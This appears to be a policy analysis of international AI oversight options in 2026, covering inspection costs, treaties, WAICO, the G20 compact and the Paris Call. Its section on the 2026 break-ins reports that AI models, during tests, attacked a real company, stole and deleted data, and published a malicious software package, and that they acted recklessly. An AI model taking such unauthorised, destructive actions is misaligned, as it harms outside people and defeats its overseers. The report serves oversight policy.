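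Delay matters even more if the agreement is to pause frontier development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind that both stop. Their chips keep improving and multiplying during the pause, so either could break the agreement and advance faster than before. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to secretly catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than 6, which gives the leader less time to notice and respond. In this example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The numbers are illustrative, but they are a good argument for developing cheap inspection methods before they are needed.

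### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI announced its case on 21 July. Anthropic reported three of its own on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 test records. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. Anthropic published the fullest account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

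Each Claude model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional organization's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

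Setting a common standard is the weakest and cheapest of the six powers, but it might have prevented all four incidents. The same outside partner had built the tests, and a rule requiring someone else to confirm that a test machine is isolated would probably have exposed the mistake.

Independent evaluation can bring its own risks. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. An international inspectorate that tests models' hacking skills should expect accidents too, and someone outside it should investigate them.

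Anthropic didn't learn of the January break-in until August, so a 15-day deadline for incident reports would not have revealed it any sooner. The model responsible was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February. A licensing body would have had to decide on that release without knowing about the break-in, the most relevant evidence.

The body could have been most useful after 21 July, when it could have told every developer to search its records for similar cases and asked for a list of the records that each search left out. Anthropic's first search missed a set of tests with internet access, and the company found the January case only while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

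An independent investigation would also have checked Anthropic's explanation, which changed. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A body that accepted the first explanation would have told companies to fix their networks but not to change their models.

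Inspectors who relied on declarations of training runs, or who only counted chips, would have missed all four break-ins. The break-ins happened during tests, each involving a single copy of a model that worked for between 10 and 34 hours, which takes a trivial amount of compute.

A licensing body would have struggled with the later evidence as well. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. There is no agreed standard for whether 30 per cent is too high for release. Anthropic is unsure what the figure means, since the newer models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

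Automatic monitoring inside the company could have stopped the tests, whereas no committee could have met in time. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Afterwards, the international body could have suspended all hacking tests without safeguards until someone had checked the networks. A short suspension seems manageable, since OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its own incident (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A long one would have been unwise, because developers also use these tests to find out what their models can do to other people's computers.

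### Trade secrets and spies

Companies will object that inspectors could leak their methods. This objection has defeated inspection before. Haydn Belfield writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. The convention still has no inspectorate. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work in their offices with the same kind of access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not granted all of that access, partly to protect intellectual property.

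The usual reply is that inspectors can test a model on the company's own machines and take away only the results. This is convincing for most safety tests, but less so for the most serious questions, such as whether a company trained a model in a way that encourages deception, because an inspector would need to see the training methods to answer them. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by letting a plant cover equipment or restrict access to some areas, as long as it addresses the inspectors' concerns another way.

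Governments have a stronger objection, because the best models are useful for spying and war. American intelligence agencies used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to collect information for themselves, so states have reason to suspect that some inspectors work for another government. States can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and an AI body could copy this rule. It could also exempt military systems, as the IAEA largely does in the nuclear powers, though some of the most dangerous uses would then go uninspected.

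The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, are currently hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the American proposal for a slowdown an attempt to curb Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance. An inspectorate that included both countries from the start would answer part of the Chinese complaint, but it would not persuade Trump, who thinks there is a race to win.

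### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the proposal that the *Global Times* attacked. On 30 November he published a more detailed version, aimed at American law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the pace of development. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

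Under Amodei's plan, as reported in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed private testers would examine each frontier model for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, release or internal use. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei would base limits on dangerous abilities rather than compute, which would cover efficient models like Kimi K2.5, but he proposes no figures and leaves an agency to set them.

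International inspection goes well beyond what the companies have accepted so far. In September, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on voluntary measures, such as using internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump calls this "self-policing".

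David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks argues that testing is a fixed cost that large laboratories can absorb but that makes no sense for the many small models businesses adapt for themselves.

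The costs support Sacks's argument if the threshold is low. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If an evaluation costs 10 million dollars and an H100 rents for 2 dollars an hour, a training run of that size costs about 14 million dollars, and the evaluation would add about 70 per cent. A run the size of Grok 4's costs 700 million dollars, and the same evaluation would add 1.4 per cent. The body could avoid this disparity by charging companies in proportion to their AI revenue instead of making each pay for its own tests.

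Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, which addresses Sacks's point about businesses with small custom models. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. Exempting more small developers to protect competition would leave more of those models uncovered. A reasonable compromise would be to exempt developers by default and test models of any size that do unusually well on a cheap screening test for dangerous skills.

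Sacks raised a different objection in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without asking anyone's permission, and that the risk of lawsuits already gives them a reason to be careful. Each company could slow down, but it would risk losing customers to the other, and a law would remove that risk. Lawsuits help only when the victim knows whom to sue. The victim of the January break-in might not have found out for a long time if Anthropic hadn't gone looking. Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation.

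Sacks also said that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with a billion-dollar contract has a reason to keep its client happy, though these ties don't show that either organization would hide a bad result. An international body would be more independent than any evaluator a company hires, because its member states could pay the inspectors and choose which company each one visits.

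### Concentration under inspection

Macron worries that powerful AI is in too few hands, and inspection could leave it in even fewer. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. The board could reject a new airline because it judged that the public didn't need another one. An AI licensing body should instead decide only whether a model is safe enough. Kahn correctly replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, but a thriving industry can still be closed to newcomers. Boeing and Airbus, for example, make nearly all the world's large airliners, though the cost of designing one would keep the number of manufacturers low even without safety rules.

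The weaker powers pose less of this danger and would probably help outsiders a little. What a French hospital or a Brazilian ministry knows about a private model comes mostly from what its developer publishes. Public test results would let them compare suppliers, and a good result from a respected inspectorate could help an unknown developer win customers who would otherwise buy from Google. Incident reports would also help smaller developers learn from others' accidents, since they can withstand fewer of their own.

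Licensing and the right to stop a training run would take some decisions away from companies, but the effect on concentration depends on who gets the votes. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the first members of the governing council are the United States and China. The treaty would leave existing models in use but forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times that. Macron's coalition of independents therefore could not train even a model like Kimi, and its members would have to keep using American and Chinese models.

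This might still be worth accepting if larger models threatened to escape human control. But before France gave up the right to build its own models, it would have good reason to demand guaranteed access to the existing ones in return, as states without nuclear weapons did for civilian nuclear technology.

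## How the organization could be founded and who would join

France and its partners could found the organization by treaty, persuade the UN General Assembly to create it, or form a club of willing states. A treaty can bind the states that ratify it, but it usually takes years. The General Assembly can create a body in months but can't give orders to states. A club can start whenever its members agree, but its rules have legal force only if members write them into their national laws.

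### A treaty that states ratify

Diplomats negotiate a treaty, a conference adopts it, and governments sign it. Signing alone rarely binds a state, because in most democracies, including France, parliament has to approve a treaty of this kind before the government can ratify it. The treaty sets its own condition for taking effect, usually a number of ratifications. It may also let states apply it provisionally before then, according to the United Nations treaty handbook. States applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for 47 years, from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995.

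President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency, the IAEA, to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union at first wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons, and it joined the negotiations only after the United States made clear that it would go ahead without the Soviets. A conference of 81 states approved the agency's statute in October 1956. The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

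The International Atomic Energy Agency came into being almost 44 months after Eisenhower's speech. At the same pace, Macron's organization would come into being in May 2030, three years after he leaves office. Ratification of the agency's statute alone took nine months, and Macron had less than eight months left in office when he spoke at the Élysée.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, has been even slower with its treaty on AI. It began to explore the idea in 2019, spent about two years drafting the treaty and adopted it in May 2024, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The EU signed that September and ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Enzai's *The World's First Multilateral AI Treaty* says five signatories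 must ratify before the treaty takes effect, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The process has been this slow even though the treaty has large exceptions for national security.

China has shown that a treaty can reach signature faster. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding treaty on 16 July 2026. One government led the project, the treaty places few demands on its members, and three ratifications are enough to bring it into force. Even at that speed, a French treaty would not be ready for signature until September 2027, four months after Macron leaves office.

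The treaty would have to set the number of ratifications it needs to take effect. A low number gets the organization started, but perhaps without any important states, while a high number, or a requirement that certain states take part, can stop it from starting at all. A League of Nations convention on the arms trade needed 14 ratifications and received 16, but never took effect because many states had ratified on condition that others did too, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if the United States and China each waited for the other to ratify. The IAEA's founders found a sensible compromise by requiring ratification by three of the five countries on their list, so that no single one could block the agency.

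### A body created by the General Assembly

Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create new bodies by resolution. A group of states drafts the resolution, diplomats negotiate the text, and the Assembly adopts it by consensus or by a vote in which no state has a veto. National parliaments don't have to ratify it. The Assembly created UNICEF, the UN's fund for children, this way in December 1946. A determined majority could probably create an AI body before Macron leaves office.

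An AI body created by the UN General Assembly would have little legal force. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and instructs the UN's own staff, but it can only make recommendations to states about how they regulate AI. The body could publish research, keep a register of incidents and test models for companies that agreed, but it couldn't enter a data centre against the wishes of the owner and the host government. Funding would also be a problem, since the United States is supposed to pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and is far behind with its payments.

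States can later strengthen a body created by the UN General Assembly by giving it its own treaty. The Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1966, and in 1979 states adopted a treaty to make it an independent agency, which it became in 1985. A similar 19-year process would be too slow for an AI body to address most of what Macron is worried about.

### A club of willing states

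Governments can form a club by issuing just a joint statement. Finance ministries have used this method several times. The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, first met in November 2008 during the banking crisis, and by April 2009 they had set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers in the world's financial system. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members write its recommendations into their own laws and review each other's progress.

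A club can also put pressure on outsiders. The G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force at a summit in Paris in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force has no treaty either, but it publishes a list of countries with poor controls, and banks are wary of doing business there. Countries that never joined change their laws to get off the list. This works because the members control much of the world's banking. An AI club would need to offer something that outsiders want about as much as access to that banking, such as the right to sell to its members' hospitals, banks and ministries.

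At the close of the G7 summit in Évian in June, Macron had already said that several democratic powers would start building a platform for common AI standards, including in cybersecurity, according to dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). But France chairs the G7 only until the end of December 2026. The United States takes over for 2027, so a platform that depended on the G7 would come under Trump's chairmanship within weeks.

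A club would best fit Macron's timetable, although it would not at first be an organization in the legal sense. The Financial Stability Board, for example, had no legal personality until 2013, when it became an association under Swiss law.

### What became of the panel France proposed in 2018

Macron has tried to found an international AI body before. In December 2018, France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, the climate panel. Independent experts would tell governments what researchers knew about AI's effects, to give them a common starting point for policy. The two countries hoped to launch it with the rest of the G7 at Biarritz in August 2019.

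The Trump administration refused. Its officials argued that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD, which had adopted principles on AI that May with American support. They also feared the panel would lead to rules that held companies back. France and Canada then put the secretariat inside the OECD, renamed the panel the Global Partnership on AI, and gave it more practical work, such as projects on data governance and the future of jobs. The United States joined after all, and the partnership started in June 2020 with 15 members, including India and the EU. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented it as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI.

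The partnership produced useful reports, with help from expert centres in Montreal and Paris. But in July 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work. The merged body kept the partnership's name and had 44 member countries. The OECD already ran a policy observatory and hosted the partnership's secretariat, so there was little reason to keep paying for two sets of meetings.

In the process, France lost the regular, authoritative assessment of the science. The partnership's experts worked on separate projects, and governments never came to treat their reports as they treat the IPCC's. France also lost the worldwide membership that the comparison with the IPCC implied. Members had to support the OECD's principles, and China never joined. Both losses were largely what it took to get the United States to join. Moving into the OECD also spared France and Canada from building an institution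 from nothing.

The same concession would be harder to make now. In 2018 France asked the United States to accept reports, and could make them less threatening by turning them into projects. To deal with loss of control, the new organization would need someone to see what happens inside American companies, and without that power it would lose much of its purpose. Even the weakened partnership took 18 months to launch, and if the new organization took as long, it would launch in March 2028.

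### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has since built something close to the original French and Canadian idea. In September 2024, an advisory group's recommendations included a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue between governments, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. Member states agreed to the panel and the dialogue that month in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly set the terms of both in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

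The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years and don't represent their governments. They summarize research on non-military AI but may not tell states what to do about it. The Assembly approved the list of experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's preliminary report of 1 July found that AI was advancing rapidly, especially in reasoning, coding and science. The risks it named include "superintelligence" that could become difficult to control, as dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* reports. The panel can warn governments about both of the dangers Macron raised, but it has no right to see companies' unreleased models and must rely largely on published evidence.

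The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting that is open to all UN members and includes companies and researchers. At the first meeting, in July, the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that UN initiatives like this one cannot produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

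At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight as first steps. In these remarks he did not say which body would provide the oversight. The panel could hardly do so under its present mandate, so states would have to change that mandate or create a new body.

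Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet his deadline. He told AFP that he would advise his successor to ensure that AI is properly regulated. He sees the problem much as Macron does. On 22 September, three days before the Élysée speech, he told the Assembly that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

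### China's organization in Shanghai

Of the competing projects, only WAICO is clearly an international organization, with a treaty, a council and a secretariat. The first 29 signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's foreign minister put the total at 38 by 12 August, and his ministry gave the same number on 9 November, according to Yicai's *外交部* (2026).

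No G7 or EU country has signed. Anna Sytnik, a Russian expert on the BRICS group of emerging economies, writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for Kommersant, that only seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation. This leaves countries that Macron could still recruit. Of the six countries outside the EU that TIME listed as possible members of his coalition of independents, only Brazil has signed up with China.

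Magliveras goes through WAICO's treaty article by article. The organization's functions are to match members who need AI with members who can supply it, train people, coordinate strategies and technical standards, support joint research and open-source software, and promote global governance within the UN framework. It covers only civilian AI. Standards are the weakest power an AI inspectorate could have, and none of the listed functions includes inspections, licences or a right to stop anything.

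Each member has one vote in WAICO's Council. The Council tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs two thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two thirds of all members. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 members could pass a decision, but the correct number is 14, because the quorum would be 20 and two thirds of 20 is 13.3. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and 18 votes would be enough. Abstentions would lower the number of votes needed if the Council's rules don't count abstaining members as voting. In that case, if WAICO had only three members, two could meet and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Magliveras considers this a serious flaw, though it would disappear once more states had ratified.

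The funding rules are looser. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which places countries in classes. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals and other governments. Sytnik notes that the treaty sets no limit on how much one donor may give and requires no public register of gifts. If the Council agreed, a Chinese AI company could therefore pay for much of the work on standards that its own products would have to meet. The treaty also creates no permanent body of independent scientists and no compulsory arbitration.

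The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification of the WAICO treaty on 6 November, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. Russia accepted the treaty by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) dates the treaty to 26 November as well, but that date probably belongs to the decree. The treaty needs three ratifications, and a third has not been widely reported, so WAICO may not have begun yet.

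WAICO's members will probably notice Chinese technology before they notice any rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training and research places over five years. He also offered 30 countries a weather-warning system, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*. At the same event, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A ministry in Nairobi that gets trained staff and a strong free model from China would have a practical reason to belong, even if it disliked the Council's voting rules.

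### Britain's Manchester Compact

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is working through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he told the General Assembly on 22 September that the G20 had used small working groups after the 2008 crisis to agree on principles that each country then applied itself. He said AI needed the same approach. He called Britain an "honest broker", although he also announced an AI alliance with the United States.

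On 30 November, Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and said he wants leaders to agree on it at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, just after Guterres's deadline. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, it would have four safeguards: humans would stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. Britain's AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

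Burnham is more worried about loss of control than about concentration. He cited a letter from AISI, which thinks, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace human oversight. AISI also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI is Britain's best asset here. Its American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

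The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, France and the EU, and it has a record of agreeing on AI. Aleksei Turobov's *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of race or rivalry where they dealt with AI governance. But diplomats can avoid quarrels by promising very little, and the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were explicitly non-binding.

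The G20 normally works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact. In November 2025, however, the other leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States had boycotted the summit and objected to the text (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). They could do the same in Manchester, but the compact would then not include the country with the leading AI developers.

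At the same Johannesburg summit, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI with human oversight and safety built in from the design stage, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. He also complained that technology was concentrating resources in a few hands and preferred open-source technology to exclusive models. Modi had made most of Macron's argument ten months before Macron did. India is not a member of WAICO, and it would be the most valuable recruit for either the French organization or the British compact.

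### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to AFP's account in Gulf News, *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He gave economic growth as one reason, saying he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also dismissed the danger, comparing people who warn about AI with people who warn about global warming. He said the Justice Department would watch the technology and government documents would from now on call it "super intelligence".

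His comparison with climate warnings is weak, because several of the people who had just called for a slowdown run the leading American AI companies and would lose sales if it happened. The race with China is a better reason, and Trump had given it in a post the day before. But it doesn't explain why he would also refuse limits that bind China equally, unless he thinks China would cheat or wants to keep a lead that equal limits might endanger.

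Trump's refusal probably reflects a broader opposition to international bodies. In January 2026 he ordered the United States out of 66 of them, including the IPCC. He is more willing to deal with China directly. Before his meeting with Xi in Washington on 24 September, officials from both countries were discussing a channel for AI concerns, Gulf News reports. Guterres urged the two countries to talk as the Americans and Soviets had done in the Cold War.

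China says it wants an organization, WAICO. Xi said on 1 November 2025 at APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that WAICO should provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on strategies, rules and technical standards, according to the official text reproduced by Fudan University. In June, the government's information office presented WAICO as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and consistent with the purposes of the UN Charter.

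Xi made China's interest clearer in his Shanghai speech when he asked states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, as quoted in The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body*. This is mainly an objection to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. He also wanted AI to stay under human control, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Yet China, like the United States, did not sign the appeal for binding safety measures that leaders of more than 20 countries issued before the Assembly. Mélenchon named China among the supporters of a world authority on AI, but the organization China founded has no authority over any developer, including Chinese ones.

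Beijing's complaint about national security has some merit. The Indian Express observes that rich countries have used environmental and labour standards to justify restricting trade, and that AI safety could be used the same way. The American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June made this easier to believe. But Washington is also trying to make states choose. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that states in both could lose their place in Pax Silica.

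### Who is in which venue

The table shows where the two leading states and the frontier developers sit.

| Venue | United States | China | Frontier developers | Most it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Attends the Dialogue, opposed the panel's list of experts | Yes | Can attend the Dialogue | Assess research, hold discussions |
| WAICO | No | Yes, founder and host | No vote, but may give money | Coordinate standards, training and projects |
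| G20 and Manchester Compact | Yes, but boycotted the 2025 summit | Yes | No vote, but Burnham consults them | Agree on principles for members to apply |
| Global Partnership on AI | Yes, through the OECD | No | No vote, but staff can serve as experts | Give advice |
| Coalition of independents | No | No | None | Build and share a model |
| US–China channel, under discussion in September | Yes | Yes | No | Exchange warnings, perhaps negotiate |

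Venues that include both the United States and China can do little more than host discussions. None of these venues gives companies a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but neither the United States nor China did. A new French organization could fill the gap only if it persuaded both governments to accept more from it than they have from any other venue.

### A body without the United States or China

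According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. If every other country joined Macron's organization and let it inspect all their data centres, the inspectors would reach 18 per cent of the total. They would reach 28 per cent if China also joined, or 90 per cent if the United States joined instead of China.

The organization could do very little about loss of control without the United States. It could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as the American and British institutes did with China's GLM-5.2. It could also buy access to closed models, test them and publish the results. But it would see a model only after release, and the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during companies' own tests. It also couldn't order an American developer to stop anything.

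An organization with the United States but without China would be far more useful, for a time. Its inspectors could examine the most capable models before release. But if they made an American company hold back a dangerous model for a year, a Chinese developer four to seven months behind would probably publish something similar before the year was over. American companies would complain, with some justification, that the rules only helped their competitors.

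An organization without either country has better prospects on concentration, because its members could build their own model. They could also use their buying power. The EU and the six other countries on TIME's list produce roughly 29 per cent of the world's output, slightly more than the United States. If their public services bought only from developers that accepted inspection and promised a year's notice before ending access, OpenAI or Google might well agree to keep the customers. Some developers might instead release their models later in these countries, as they already do occasionally in the EU.

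Such a promise would bind the company but not its government, and it would not have stopped the American order to Anthropic in June. To be protected from the American government, members would need to already hold the model's weights. The organization could therefore give its members a say over their own model, which would probably be some months behind the best, but not over the American and Chinese models that most of the world would keep using. Countries outside the organization would gain only if the members published the weights or shared access.

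Macron could also start without the two powers and hope that they join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France or China, and both joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union had written most of that treaty together and belonged from the start. The International Criminal Court, a more worrying precedent, opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia. When it investigated Americans and their allies, the Trump administration put sanctions on its judges. An AI organization that tried to police American companies without the United States as a member could expect similar treatment.

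If Trump and Xi agreed on something, such as warning each other about dangerous incidents, an existing organization could offer to run the system for them and extend it to other countries. It would be more useful to them if it already had trained inspectors and tested standards. Britain's institute has more of both than France does, so Macron's successor might get further by building on the Manchester Compact than by founding a rival.

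## What France obtained in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security at a meeting that Macron hosted. They promised common tests for frontier models, warnings about serious incidents and ways to switch models off. The Call does not create an organization or address the concentration of AI in a few hands.

### The meeting

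About 50 people took part, some in Paris and others by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, the US Treasury secretary, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on an Élysée communiqué. Executives of seven companies also took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. The list includes no EU official, although the EU already has a binding law on frontier models.

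The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of the G7 summit at Évian. On 17 June, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis joined the leaders there for a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, according to SecurityWeek. Washington's order to Anthropic five days earlier had deepened European distrust of American dominance in technology. By November the subject had narrowed to safety.

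France organized the meeting quickly. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) announced it three days in advance as a gathering of practitioners, researchers and people from industry. Jiji Press reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan received notice only in the second half of the week before the meeting. If the draft declaration came with the invitation, governments had at most a few days to study it, which may help explain why so few signed.

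### What the signatories promised

The Call has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. Some promises are much firmer than others, as the verbs in the English text on Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) show.

| Subject | Who promises | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | All | "are committed to establishing" |
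| Publication of non-sensitive test results | All | "agree to publish" |
| Compliance with national safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" for clear laws |
| Disclosure of abilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | commit to support it "where appropriate" |
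| Means of shutting a model down | Developers | "commit to implement" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Better reporting of serious incidents | All | "recognize the value" |
| International cooperation mechanism | All | "exploring whether" it would help |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" |

The common framework is to cover hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the risks of increasingly autonomous models, including loss of control. The signatories don't say how much risk is too much. For the technical work, they look to existing groups, especially the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of government testing institutes grew out of an agreement among eleven governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Working through it is sensible because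 the United States, Britain and Japan belong to it and can cooperate on tests without signing anything in Paris.

Publishing results in a standard format would be useful because developers can now measure the same ability in very different ways. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 10 per cent of its attempts. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. One developer could report 10 per cent and another 65 per cent for equally capable models. A standard format would require both to state the number of attempts, and a shared public repository would let a hospital or ministry compare the results. But the Call doesn't name anyone to run the repository or to decide which results are too sensitive to publish. If developers made that decision themselves, they could withhold their worst results.

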